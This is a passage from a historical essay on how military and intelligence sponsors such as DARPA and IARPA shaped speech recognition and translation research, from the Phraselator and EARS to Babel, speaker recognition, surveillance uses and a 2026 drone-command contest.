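The Phraselator also relied on a fixed list of English phrases, for which it played recorded translations. According to Wayne, American forces had used it in Kosovo and Afghanistan by 2002, and in Afghanistan it helped with protecting troops, medical services and civil affairs. It is the clearest case of a DARPA speech recogniser being used in war. But Wayne was reporting on his own agency's work, and gave no figures on how often people understood the recordings or did what they were asked.

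A soldier could use it to ask a villager a question, but it could not translate the answer, so the villager had to nod, point or hold up fingers.

DARPA planned to fix this in two stages through its Babylon programme. A "One-plus-One" device would use the soldier's question to predict the reply. After "How many people are in the house?", it might recognise only numbers and a few phrases such as "I don't know", and play the English equivalent. Restricting the possible replies makes recognition much easier, but the device would miss a reply like "Ask my brother" if nobody had anticipated it. Wayne expected to have prototypes in the field within six months.

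The second stage was full two-way translation, with prototypes to follow in 18 to 24 months for Arabic, Chinese, Dari, Farsi and Pashto. The machine would recognise the words, convert them into a representation of meaning that did not depend on either language, and generate speech in the other language. It would still work only for certain subjects.

Two-way translation took longer to mature. DARPA continued the work in its TRANSTAC programme, and Boland's *Fighting Words* still described it as ongoing research around 2011. By then American troops had tried several TRANSTAC systems in Iraq. The systems were meant to let troops talk to local people when no human translator was available, so even a successful device would not have replaced interpreters.

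NIST tested TRANSTAC systems by having American troops and native speakers act out scenes such as a checkpoint or a house search. Judges counted how many questions and answers the systems conveyed in ten minutes. This count was more useful than word error rate because repetitions and misunderstandings took up time and lowered it. But the participants were cooperative and knew they were in a test, while a frightened driver at a real checkpoint may mumble, shout or refuse to speak to a machine.

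Phone apps now translate two-way conversations in many languages, so soldiers can use much the same technology as tourists. Boland reported that DARPA believed companies might neglect less common languages because they were unprofitable, and that military users need greater accuracy than commercial products offer.

### Voice input in today's fighters

By 2004 recognisers had become accurate enough to meet Howard's condition, at least in tests. Barry and Williamson evaluated DynaSpeak, SRI's recogniser for handheld computers and other small devices, on speech recorded in three military aircraft. It got about 1.5% of words wrong in a turboprop whose pilots wore boom microphones, 1.1% in a similar aircraft whose pilots wore oxygen masks, and 2.0% in a modified F-16. At a 1.1% error rate, only about one in 18 five-word commands would contain a mistake.

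Those figures somewhat overstate performance. The researchers compared 18 combinations of settings on the same recordings, and the figures come from the best one. The vocabularies ranged from 35 to 61 words and phrases, and the speakers followed prompts, which usually makes people pronounce words more clearly. The figures are also averages across pilots, whose results differed widely. With slightly worse settings, the error rate at 3 g ranged from zero for one pilot to 18% for another.

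DynaSpeak also removed the Army's old objection, because pilots could use it without training it first. Training earlier experimental systems had taken up to an hour, according to Air Force Materiel Command. SRI and Adacel then adapted the software for the F-35, the newest American fighter.

The F-35's designers gave speech a modest role. Speech Technology's *Speech Technologies Take to the Skies in Newest Fighter Jet* reported that the pilot would press a switch before speaking, as in the AFTI/F-16. Voice would control no critical flight or tactical functions, and the pilot could also do everything by hand. This is sensible for safety, but it also means pilots never have to use the voice system.

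One F-35 pilot told an interviewer anonymously that voice input was too inconsistent under g-forces to rely on and that he had not met anyone who used it, though this is only one opinion. The European Typhoon fighter also offers voice input, and its pilots record templates of their own voices, much as the AFTI/F-16 pilots did. Speech recognition has reached combat aircraft, but there is little public evidence that it makes much difference to how pilots fly them.

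### Giving orders to drones

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that would let one person direct a fleet of drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) called for a way to turn a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. Companies would compete in short rounds and drop out if they failed one. Winners could move directly to contracts for equipping combat forces.

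Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led one of the sponsoring groups, wanted operators to describe "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus. Such instructions are far beyond what the AFTI/F-16's sets of 25 words could express. An officer might say, "Keep two drones over the bridge until noon, but don't let them cross the river." The software has to extract a number, a place, a time and a prohibition, the same kind of slots that air travel systems filled in the 1990s. Donovan also required that the human always understand what the system is doing and why. The software could help by showing the officer its interpretation before any vehicle moves.

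Several companies with large consumer or office businesses took an interest. For a US drone swarm trial, OpenAI joined two defence firms that the Pentagon had selected. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites unnamed people who said OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or choose targets. That role is limited but important, because a translation error could lead the drones to carry out the wrong order.

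Elon Musk's companies also entered, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Anthropic submitted a proposal while arguing with the Defense Department over limits on military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google's submission advanced, but the company withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). DARPA had paid for speech research in the 1980s partly because the military could not count on industry to produce what it needed, but now the Pentagon was asking companies to adapt technology they had built mainly for other customers.

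On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the contest had brought companies together to develop and demonstrate software for assigning tasks to many kinds of vehicle. Progress in a competition is not evidence that combat units direct drones by speech, which remains a plan as far as the public record shows.

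### Was the military need ever met?

Military money produced useful speech technology, but it only partly met military needs. The secure telephone was a clear success, though people used it to talk to each other rather than to a machine. Among machines that people speak to, training systems for controllers worked well enough to stay in regular use, and the Phraselator was better than gestures when no interpreter was available. Sponsors most often cited the need for people in combat to control equipment by voice. On the public evidence, nobody has met that need, except to the limited extent that some pilots may now change a display or a radio channel by speaking.

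Poor speech recognition explains much of the armed forces' limited use of these systems up to the 1990s, but it doesn't explain why speech has only a modest role in the F-35. Most of the cockpit voice commands that engineers tested duplicated a button or switch, so speech had to be at least as dependable as that control. John Pierce compared talking to a computer with driving a car by reins, and his comparison has proved more accurate for cockpits than for telephones.

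Speech may be more useful for commanding drone fleets than it was for operating the F-16's radio, because the alternative is much slower. No switch can express an order that combines several vehicles, a deadline and a forbidden area, and typing it takes time. But the officer giving such an order may be tired, frightened and surrounded by noise, and the contest will have to show that the software can still interpret the order correctly.

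## How did the wish to monitor conversations shape the technology?

Intelligence agencies wanted to search speech such as intercepted telephone calls, and from 2002 a series of DARPA and IARPA programmes pushed research towards ordinary conversation, foreign languages and bad recordings. People on an intercepted call slur words, interrupt and switch languages. An officer directing drones by voice can repeat an order that the software misses, but these speakers are talking to each other and do not know that a machine is involved, so they do not adapt to it.

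### Reading instead of listening

Charles Wayne's 2002 talk is the clearest public statement of what the sponsors wanted. He managed the TIDES and EARS programmes in DARPA's Information Awareness Office, whose goal was "Total Information Awareness". This plan, led by the former national security adviser John Poindexter, aimed to detect terrorist plots by combining data from many sources. Wayne said this required the United States to exploit vast amounts of speech and text in many languages.

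Linguists had to listen to recordings one by one, and too few people in defence, intelligence or law enforcement knew the languages. Wayne thought hiring more linguists could not solve the problem. Software that picked out promising recordings helped only a little, because machines got 15–30% of words wrong in broadcasts and 25–50% in conversations. EARS aimed to reduce both error rates to 5–10% within five years, in English, Chinese and Arabic. Analysts could then "use their eyes, not their ears". TIDES would supply programs to find relevant documents, extract facts from them, summarise them and translate them into English.

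Wayne predicted that EARS, combined with other technologies, would make analysts 10 to 100 times as productive. Reading transcripts instead of listening to recordings could account for little of that gain, since most people read less than twice as fast as others talk. Nearly all of it would have to come from analysts skipping recordings that software had classified as irrelevant.

He also wanted a "rich transcript" that showed who was speaking, where sentences ended and when speakers corrected themselves. Someone dictating a letter can say "full stop", but people on a monitored telephone call do not, so the machine has to work out the punctuation. According to *Structural Metadata Research in the EARS Program*, combining the words with grammar and with the rhythm and melody of the speech helped with this task. Software that transcribes office meetings now does much the same job.

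Congress closed the Information Awareness Office in 2003 over privacy concerns, but let DARPA continue a few of its projects, including automated processing of speech and text in several languages.

### What EARS achieved

Nelson Morgan, a speech researcher at Berkeley, explained in Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* that DARPA's funding for speech had declined in the late 1990s, when people often said the problem was essentially solved. Recognizing conversational speech was still unsolved, and the EARS program aimed to cut its error rate by a factor of five.

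The researchers first needed many more recorded conversations. Real intercepts were unsuitable because they are secret and nobody has agreed to their use, so the Linguistic Data Consortium paid volunteers to talk to strangers by telephone, a method already used for Switchboard. Cieri, Miller and Walker (2004) report in *The Fisher Corpus* that 16,454 calls, or 2,742 hours of speech, were collected in just over eleven months. A computer set a new topic each day, and one was terrorism.

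Careful transcription took about 20 hours for each hour of one speaker's side of a call, and would have taken more than 100,000 hours in total. The consortium and BBN developed quick methods that took about six hours for each hour of speech and skipped most punctuation and background noises. In early experiments, recognisers trained on the quick transcripts did as well as those trained on careful ones, so quick transcription produced more useful training data for the same amount of work.

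*Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) describes IBM's use of 2,100 hours of such data. The company also changed how it trained its hidden Markov models. Ordinary training makes the correct transcript as probable as possible. IBM's method also used wrong transcripts that the recogniser scored as likely, and adjusted the sound measurements so that the correct one scored higher. The error rate on the 2003 test fell from 20.4%, the best result that year, to 16.1%.

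In 2004, a joint system from BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI got 13.5% of words wrong on a different set of telephone conversations (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005, *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English conversational telephone speech recognition system*). *Advances in transcription of broadcast news and conversational telephone speech* (Matsoukas, Gauvain and colleagues, 2006) reports that error rates had fallen since May 2002 by 51% for telephone calls and 47% for broadcasts. The telephone error rate must therefore have started at about 27.5%, and a fivefold cut would have brought it to 5.5%. EARS missed that target, but DARPA moved on only about halfway through the programme's planned five years. Halving the error rate in just over two years was fast progress for a field that had struggled with conversation throughout the 1990s.

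### From transcripts to answers

GALE, the successor to EARS and TIDES, had the more radical aim of "eliminating the need for linguists and analysts", according to DARPA's call for proposals, which Military.com quoted in *DARPA* (2005). The software was meant to transcribe Arabic and Chinese speech, translate it and use the result to answer questions. DARPA hired three teams and could drop the weakest each year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation*.

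The slides *Language Research at DARPA* (Olive, 2006) illustrate the kind of work the agency had in mind with sample questions about a named person's biography, the relationship between two people, and someone's meetings on a given topic. GALE's engineers called answering such questions "distillation".

Human editors changed the machine's output until it meant the same as a reference translation, and the organisers scored it by counting the changes. In one of Olive's examples, the reference described an assassination by al-Qaeda in the Iraqi city of Baquba. The machine translated "al-Qaeda" literally as "base", and Baquba as "the city of penalty". The editors needed 11 changes in 33 words, so the translation counted as 67% accurate, although it was missing the names of the organisation and the city, which an analyst would probably have searched for first.

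Olive put accuracy in 2006 at 55% for translations of text and 35% for translations of speech, and aimed for 95% within five years. Bonnie Dorr, who later managed GALE, told Boland that the error rate for Arabic audio had fallen from 35% to 10% by the end of the programme. Both sets of figures come from managers describing their own programme, and they may not use the same measure, since Olive's 35% was accuracy and Dorr's was an error rate.

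US Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, used an early system to monitor the Arabic press and broadcasts. Robinson reports in *Soldiers Search Syntax* that about 5,000 Arabic articles arrived each week and that analysts sent only about 300 to human translators. One machine could follow four television channels and deliver a translated transcript within five minutes. The machines created more work for people because they let the command monitor material it had previously ignored. According to Olive's slides, the office grew from two people, who had worked only in English, to 19 by March 2006, including four linguists.

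GALE concentrated on newsreaders and printed news, whose language is fairly formal. BOLT, which began in 2011, moved to dialect, slang, email and text messages. Dorr said these are harder to translate partly because speakers of some languages regularly leave out the subject of a sentence, and an English translation needs one.

### Speech on bad radios

Another DARPA programme, RATS, dealt with radio so noisy or distorted that ordinary recognisers failed. Brno University of Technology's *DARPA Robust Automatic Transcription of Speech (RATS)* gives its purpose as handling signals important to military intelligence. Despite the "transcription" in its name, it had four more modest tasks:

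- to find the parts of a recording that contain speech
- to identify the language
- to recognise the speaker
- to find chosen keywords

*The RATS Collection* (Graff, Walker and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Linguistic Data Consortium made the test material. Nobody can reliably label barely audible speech, so the consortium first labelled clear telephone calls. It then transmitted them over eight radio links, about 50 metres across its offices, at low power and with some receivers deliberately mistuned. Software lined up each degraded copy with the original and transferred the labels. On the worst link, listeners typically thought they could understand between half and three-quarters of the speech.

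All the systems beat the second-phase target for detecting speech. Each team's main system also beat the target for identifying languages at most sample lengths. Results for finding keywords and identifying speakers were more mixed. The consortium's recordings left out moving radios, which matter in war. But according to slides by Graff and colleagues, DARPA also ran closed tests on operational data, so it did not rely entirely on the simulated recordings.

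Dorr said that linguists listening to a noisy channel had a 0.5–2.5% chance of finding relevant material, and that RATS should raise this to 90%. The first figure is probably low because people rarely say anything relevant. If so, a better detector could not raise it and could only save the linguists from listening to irrelevant speech.

### A new language in a week

IARPA's Babel programme, which ran from 2012 to 2016, addressed a different shortage. In *Babel*, a briefing for researchers, Harper described an agency that had acquired thousands of hours of speech in a newly important language but had few analysts who understood it and no speech technology for it. Building a recogniser normally took months or years.

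Each year the research teams practised on several languages and then received a surprise language. The surprise language in 2013 was Vietnamese, and Fiscus and Chen report that the teams had four weeks to build a system. By 2016 NIST allowed one week. Teams might get 40 to 80 hours of transcribed telephone calls, or as little as three hours.

*Low-Resource Speech Recognition and Keyword-Spotting* (Gales, Knill and Ragni, 2017) reports that recognisers trained on so little data got 30–70% of words wrong. A transcript with that many errors is hard to read, but the recording can still be searched if the recogniser keeps its less likely guesses as well as its best one. It stores them in a lattice, a network of competing words with a probability for each. If the best guess for part of a call is "near the bank", but the lattice also gives "tank" a probability of 30%, a search of the lattice for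 "tank" will find the call, while a search of the best transcript will not. The speaker may have said "bank", so searching the lattice finds more of the right calls but also more wrong ones.

Babel's main score weighed the two kinds of error:

score = 1 − (miss rate + 999.9 × false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is tiny because the organisers counted every second of audio as a chance for a false alarm. Suppose callers say a keyword 10 times in 10 hours, and the system finds seven of these but also raises five false alarms. The miss rate is 0.3. The false alarm rate is 5 ÷ 35,990, or about 0.00014, which the formula multiplies by about 1,000 to get 0.14. The score is 1 − 0.3 − 0.14, or 0.56.

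In this example, a miss lowers the score about as much as 3.6 false alarms. If callers say the word only once in the 10 hours, a miss counts as much as 36 false alarms. The organisers averaged the scores over all keywords, so a rare name counted as much as a common word. This averaging suits an analyst looking for a particular person or place, whereas word error rate gives more weight to common words.

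Gales and his colleagues at Cambridge found ways to work with little data. Most languages had no pronunciation dictionary, so they used each word's spelling as a guide to its sound. In Tok Pisin, Kazakh and Telugu, this gave error rates within one percentage point of those with a dictionary. They also collected text from the web, which for Pashto increased the total from 535,000 words to 105 million. The error rate fell only from 44.1% to 43.8%, but the search score for words missing from the original transcripts rose from 0.24 to 0.41. Other groups trained neural networks on several languages at once, so that what a network learned about sounds in those languages could be used for a new one.

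The final surprise language was Georgian. The programme's goals were a search score of 0.60 and a word error rate of 50%. *The Kaldi OpenKWS System* (Trmal, Wiesner and colleagues, 2017) reports a system that reached 0.70 and 38%. Nine of the ten participants used parts of the free Kaldi toolkit. Anyone, including speakers of neglected languages, could therefore build recognisers for those languages using methods developed to meet an intelligence agency's requirement.

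Commercial developers later took another approach to covering many languages. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, far more than any Babel team had. Whisper also needs no pronunciation dictionary and uses one network for many languages. Babel was an early large test of both ideas, but neither began there, and the amount of training data mattered more to Whisper.

### Recognising the speaker

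An agency may care more about who is calling than about what the caller says. In the 1960s, examiners identified speakers by comparing voiceprints by eye. Statistical speaker recognition later replaced them. It produces a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a match.

The classic method used two models, one of the known person's speech and one of speech in general. A new recording that was 20 times as probable under the first model as under the second scored 20, or the logarithm of 20. In newer systems, a neural network reduces each recording to a list of a few hundred numbers. Designers train the network to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people. The score measures how similar two lists are.

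Two recordings of the same person always differ somewhat. *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems*, an overview of NIST's tests, lists several reasons, including the time between recordings, the telephone, background noise, mood and health. The scores for matching and non-matching pairs therefore overlap. A high threshold misses more of the people an agency is looking for, and a low one flags more strangers. Some researchers summarise a system by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally likely. This figure doesn't show how many false alarms are worth accepting for each additional hit, which is the decision that matters most to a user.

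NIST has made that decision explicit in its speaker recognition evaluations by giving each kind of error a weight and assuming how often the target is speaking. In 2005, it assumed that 1% of recordings contained the target and treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Lower scores were better, and a system that could not tell voices apart would score 1. For the 2019 telephone test, according to *A Human-Centered Risk Evaluation of Biometric Systems Using Conjoint Analysis* (2024), NIST weighted the two errors equally and assumed that 1% or 0.5% of recordings contained the target.

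A detector that finds 90% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else scores about 0.2 by the 2005 formula, which is good. By the 2019 formula, when targets make up 1% of the people tested, the same detector scores 1.09, which is worse than never flagging anyone.

Monitoring often involves much rarer targets than NIST assumed. Suppose an agency runs the same detector on a million calls, of which 100 involve someone it is looking for:

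| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 target calls | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 other calls | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The detector flags 10,089 calls, but only 90 of those flags, or 0.9%, are correct. For half the flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 of the calls it should ignore.

The value of this result depends on how the agency uses the flags. If analysts check every flagged call, the detector has reduced their work by 99% but missed ten of the 100 target calls. If the agency treats a flag as grounds for suspicion, it will be wrong about more than 99% of the flagged calls. Checking the flagged calls also means that strangers listen to 9,999 other calls to find the 90 target calls.

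NIST's tests have also influenced which problems researchers study. According to *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (2025), the field somewhat neglects telephone speech, but the evaluations have kept attention on noisy telephone conversations. The 2024 round also included audio from videos.

### Who uses it?

The best public evidence about intelligence agencies comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The Intercept reported in 2015 that the NSA was turning intercepted calls into rough transcripts and searching them for keywords, and had done so in Iraq and Afghanistan. A second article, in 2018, described how the agency used speaker recognition to find known people in its recordings. The documents do not make clear how many calls the NSA processed this way, how many involved Americans, or which of its tools came from DARPA's programmes. The NSA and DARPA did,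 however, want much the same things.

Police use of speech technology is widespread but uneven. In a survey for Interpol that Morrison and colleagues published in 2016, 44 of 91 responding agencies said they could identify speakers, though many relied on human experts. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that Chinese police were building a national database of voice samples with help from the speech technology company iFlytek. In the United States, the police supplier Axon introduced software in 2024 that drafts police reports from body camera audio. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when they use AI for a report and to keep the first draft.

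American prisons record most inmates' calls. The Intercept and The Appeal reported in 2019 that prisons in several states had collected voiceprints from inmates, and that the technology had been developed partly with Defense Department money. The software could also track the voices of people outside who called more than one prisoner. In December 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that Securus, a prison telephone company, had trained a language model on years of inmates' calls and was testing it to detect planned crimes.

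Immigration authorities in the United States have checked the identity of some released migrants by comparing their voices with a stored voiceprint when they report by telephone. Since 2017, Germany's asylum office has used software to estimate an applicant's dialect from a short recording, as evidence of where the person comes from. Estimating dialect is a form of language identification, one of the tasks in RATS, but here the speaker bears the consequences of an error.

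Most of these reports show that an organisation bought or used a system. They rarely show how often it was right.

### Scarce linguists and cheap listening

The sponsors had more recordings than their staff could review promptly. On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted two Arabic messages that referred to something happening the next day, but it did not translate them until 12 September. In 2004 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had left more than 120,000 hours of recordings in languages associated with terrorism unreviewed. It makes little sense to leave lawfully collected recordings unheard because nobody has time. However, the September messages are weaker evidence for faster translation than they seem, because they named no place or target.

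The shortage of linguists also protected people, because an agency that needs a person to listen to every call has to choose whose calls are worth the time. Software largely removes this limit. Laws may still restrict what the agency collects, but it can search everything it has, including calls it recorded years earlier for another reason.

Sterne and Sawhney (2022), in *The Acousmatic Question and the Will to Datafy*, object more broadly to the desire of companies and states to turn voices into data and classify the speakers. They argue that better accuracy would not solve this problem. They are especially suspicious of projects to include "low-resource" languages. One example is a study that paid poor villagers in India to record speech, although some lacked the smartphone or internet connection needed to use the results. Babel was a different kind of project, but it fits their argument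 in one respect, because its purpose was to make a language searchable by outsiders who did not speak it.

Sterne and Sawhney's case is strongest on consent. The volunteers who made the Fisher calls knew they were being recorded and were paid. According to the 2019 reports, some prisoners had to give a voice sample or lose the use of the telephone, and the people they called had even less say. Sterne and Sawhney's practical alternative, paying human transcribers properly, would work for a university meeting but would not help an agency with thousands of hours of speech in a language few of its staff understand. It would also put a human listener on every call.

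The claim that accuracy is beside the point is less convincing. In the example of a million calls, reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would mean that staff listened to roughly 9,000 fewer innocent calls. But a more accurate detector would also let the same staff search ten times as many calls, bringing the number of innocent calls they heard back to about 10,000.

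## How far did military sponsors steer the research?

Babel's researchers worked on telephone calls in Pashto and Georgian because an intelligence agency paid them to. Much of the earlier research was less closely tied to its sponsor's needs, and people still disagree about how far sponsors steered it. Some researchers remember almost complete freedom, while others think sponsors steered the work by choosing the problems. Critics of military funding add that academics didn't notice this because the work was called "basic research". Programmes with civilian sponsors provide a partial check, because they show what speech researchers did without military funding.

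### Who wrote the military justifications?

The best-known testimony that sponsors did little steering comes from Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford University whose work there was supported by ARPA from 1965. In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray, 1989), he recalled that his early proposals briefly stated what he thought was important and roughly how he would do it. The technical content came entirely from his group, and nobody objected if he switched problems halfway through the year. When his results looked promising, Licklider, then running ARPA's computing office for the second time, told him to double his budget.

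In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research that had no direct relationship to a military function. Stanford's researchers tried to explain the military value of their work, although Feigenbaum said that what they knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". ARPA's staff thought these explanations were silly and began writing their own, which the researchers didn't see. Students later obtained the paperwork under the Freedom of Information Act and showed it to John McCarthy, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, who didn't recognise the descriptions of his own work.

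The story is about AI at Stanford, not speech, and Feigenbaum told it about twenty years afterwards. If it is accurate, a military justification on file is poor evidence of what a researcher was trying to do. But ARPA decided who could work on a large scale. Feigenbaum said a typical National Science Foundation grant then provided at most $50,000–75,000, too little to build a big experimental system. BBN's speech contract with ARPA was worth over $1 million a year. Feigenbaum also admitted that people outside ARPA's circle saw an "in" group and an "out" group, and that he belonged to the "in" group.

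Speech researchers had less freedom than Feigenbaum describes, because they had to meet the targets that Newell's group had set in 1971. By 1975 ARPA's new director, George Heilmeier, also wanted to know which part of the Defense Department needed each project and would help pay for it. That April, Licklider warned contractors that Heilmeier had criticised the speech understanding programme for having no connection to a project that the armed services would take over.

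Licklider also told them what Heilmeier thought the computing office could usefully do. Heilmeier's list included detecting key words in a stream of speech. It also included speech understanding, but only if the military had a clear use for it, and he had been even less enthusiastic until a few days earlier. Licklider's own list included letting people talk to computers in natural, continuous speech. A keyword detector is mainly useful for monitoring other people's conversations, so the two men disagreed about what speech research was for. Besides the programme's mixed results, Heilmeier's attitude may be another reason why ARPA did not renew it in 1976.

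The armed services could be much more exact about what they wanted. At ARPA's November 1975 workshop, according to the minutes by Science Applications, Inc., Bruno Beek of the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center described a voice-operated lock on trial at Texas Instruments. The Air Force required it to reject no more than 1% of authorised people and admit no more than 2% of impostors. A visitor inserted a badge and repeated phrases, which the machine picked at random from 32 sentences to prevent entry with a tape recording. With more than 170 speakers, it wrongly rejected about 0.3% and admitted about 1% of impostors. The Air Force steered this work closely, but the product was small and well defined.

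### Choosing the problem

Kenneth Church, a language researcher who once worked at Microsoft, recalls that someone at a conference asked one of his Microsoft colleagues why he worked on translation out of English when much of the field was working on translation into it. The colleague suggested that Microsoft wanted to sell to the rest of the world, whereas the US government wanted to listen to it.

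DARPA's TIDES, GALE and BOLT programmes all translated foreign languages into English. Under the noisy-channel approach, which IBM carried over from speech to translation, a system needs a language model of the language it translates into. There was plenty of text for building a model of English but little for a language such as Pashto. A system that translates into Pashto also has to choose word endings that English does not have. Researchers whose scores depended on good English could put off both problems.

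The EARS and GALE programs could leave out speech synthesis because their sponsor only needed to listen, whereas a telephone company needs a synthetic voice to answer its customers.

The sponsors' choice of problem did not determine everything that followed. Developers could use the same translated documents to train a translation system in either direction, and companies did. In its shared tests, DARPA set the task and the scoring but left the method open, so BBN's statistical methods could compete with Carnegie Mellon's hand-written rules in 1987.

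Church also explains how sponsors chose the problems. He compares a programme manager to an estate agent, who owns neither the house nor the money and has to bring a buyer and a seller together. It was easy to find researchers with something to sell but hard to find government agencies that needed the results, and Church thinks Charles Wayne was unusually good at learning what those agencies would support. Church admired Wayne and belonged to the field that benefited, but his account fits the speech programmes after 1985 better than Feigenbaum's memories of the 1960s do.

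### Does "basic research" hide the connection?

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, make a stronger claim about military steering. They collected 7,187 documents from Defense Department calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023, searched them by computer and read a selection closely. Officially, basic research is done without a specific application in mind. Yet in a 2024 call for a faculty fellowship, the department invited "blue sky" ideas but asked for work related to long-term national security needs. The programme was also meant to train students for the defence workforce. In a call labelled basic research, the Army mentioned that better remote sensing could help to aim artillery.

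In their view, academics who want the money learn to describe their problems in military terms, while the label lets them see their work as unrelated to war. They call this "mutual enlistment" because the sponsors also take ideas from the academics.

Widder and colleagues provide good evidence of how the calls were worded, but weaker evidence of what happened afterwards, because they did not study the contracts or the research. Some of their examples also suggest that the military followed academic trends, since new techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after they became fashionable in universities. As late as 2017 and 2018, some calls described deep learning as too fragile for military use, and several ruled it out. IARPA, however, had already spent years funding neural networks in Babel, so sponsors did not all share the same view.

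It is hard to prove that sponsors concealed the purpose of the research from the main speech contractors. Wayne explained in public that EARS was for intelligence analysts, and in its call for GALE proposals DARPA wrote of eliminating the need for them. Anyone who worked on either programme would have known its purpose. The claim of concealment is more convincing for people the sponsors did not fund directly. A student who trains a recogniser on Switchboard with a free Kaldi recipe may never find out who paid for the recordings.

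Feigenbaum's story also supports Widder and colleagues in one respect. Stanford's researchers could feel free of military aims partly because someone in Washington was stating those aims on their behalf, in documents they did not see.

### Telephone companies in America and Japan

Civilian sponsors paid for a good deal of speech research during the same decades. IBM developed its statistical method for office dictation, and Bell Laboratories worked for a telephone company that employed thousands of operators. The service AT&T introduced in 1992 recognised five phrases, such as "collect" and "calling card", and soon handled more than a billion calls a year. Because callers might say, "Um, collect call, please", Bell's researchers designed the recogniser to find the key phrase among other words. AT&T used keyword detection, one of Heilmeier's military priorities, to save on wages.

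In Japan, Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT) helped develop linear prediction in the 1960s. In 1981 it opened ANSER, a service that let bank customers check their accounts by telephone. Its recogniser had to handle only digits and a few control words, spoken by any caller.

A more ambitious Japanese project began in 1986 at ATR, a new research institute near Osaka funded by companies and a government-backed technology fund. The project aimed to build a telephone that could interpret between languages. There, Alex Waibel and colleagues developed the time-delay neural network, which detects the same sound patterns at successive moments, so their exact timing matters less. In a test on the Japanese consonants "b", "d" and "g", it identified 98.5% correctly, against 93.7% for a hidden Markov model. The test was narrow, but it came more than twenty years before neural networks became the main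 method in speech recognition.

In January 1993, ATR, Carnegie Mellon and German partners demonstrated machine-interpreted calls between Japan, the United States and Germany. The callers talked about registering for a conference, which kept the vocabulary small. Soldiers did not get prototypes of a two-way translator until a decade later.

Japanese civil research may have increased American military spending. Koch and Peterson write that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers for AI, motivated DARPA to start a $1 billion programme. Under this programme, called Strategic Computing, the agency returned to speech recognition.

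### SUNDIAL and Verbmobil

The European Commission helped pay for SUNDIAL, a project that ran from 1988 to 1993 and built systems that answered telephone enquiries about flights and trains in English, French, German and Italian. It took 170 person-years of work by partners in five countries. At the start, Tech Monitor reported that the project would receive around £22 million. That is about £130,000 per person-year, which seems high for the time, so the figure may include the partners' own contributions.

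*The SUNDIAL Speech Understanding and Dialogue Project* (Fraser, 1993) contrasts SUNDIAL with DARPA's concurrent air travel programme, ATIS. DARPA concentrated on improving the separate components, above all the recogniser. SUNDIAL's designers believed that a mediocre recogniser could be good enough if the conversation gave callers a chance to correct it. They began with recordings of people calling British Airways, then had volunteers call a hidden person whose voice sounded artificial. People who thought they were talking to a computer used fewer words and simpler grammar, and almost never talked over the other party.

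The finished system could check a doubtful word by asking, "Was that from Berlin?" It could also repeat the word before its next question, as in "From Berlin. What time of day does it leave?", which saved a turn and still let the caller object. If a call was going badly, the Italian system passed it to a human agent.

In trials of the Italian system, first-time users completed more than 75% of their tasks. Members of the project team completed more than 95%, presumably because they knew how to talk to it. Fraser reports success rates of up to 96.6%, but the trials of the English system were small and at least one used his own company's staff. Still, these trials covered whole telephone conversations, which DARPA did not officially test until the Communicator evaluation in 2000. CSELT, an Italian partner, later spun off the speech company Loquendo, which Nuance bought in 2011.

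Germany's Verbmobil cost about twice as much as ARPA's 1971–76 programme after inflation, by a rough conversion. The research ministry and companies spent 166.5 million marks on it between 1993 and 2000, with the companies providing 31%. The ministry wanted to give Germany a leading international position in language technology, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Project Verbmobil*.

Verbmobil translated conversations between people who were, for example, arranging a business meeting. *Verbmobil*, a project page from the German AI research centre DFKI, describes a 1995 demonstrator that had a vocabulary of 1,292 German words and translated them into English. The 1997 prototype had a vocabulary of 2,500 words and also translated from Japanese, but with only 400 words. The second phase aimed for about 10,000 words in German and English, translation in both directions, and access by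 mobile phone.

Verbmobil's users wanted to understand each other, so the researchers worked on features of speech that a transcript leaves out. "Tuesday" can be a question or an agreement depending on intonation, and the system used such clues in translation. Other researchers on the project tried to detect anger and to repair sentences that speakers had corrected halfway through. In *Verbmobil*, Wahlster describes a final system that ran five translation methods in parallel. He reports that more than 80% of translations were approximately correct and that 90% of dialogue tasks succeeded. The word "approximately" makes the first figure hard to compare with others, and the system covered only three business subjects.

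The clearest link between Verbmobil and a mass product is Franz Josef Och, who worked on the project's statistical translation at Aachen. He then moved to a university institute in California that did translation research for DARPA, and in 2004 to Google, where he led the development of Google Translate.

### Defence research in Britain and NATO

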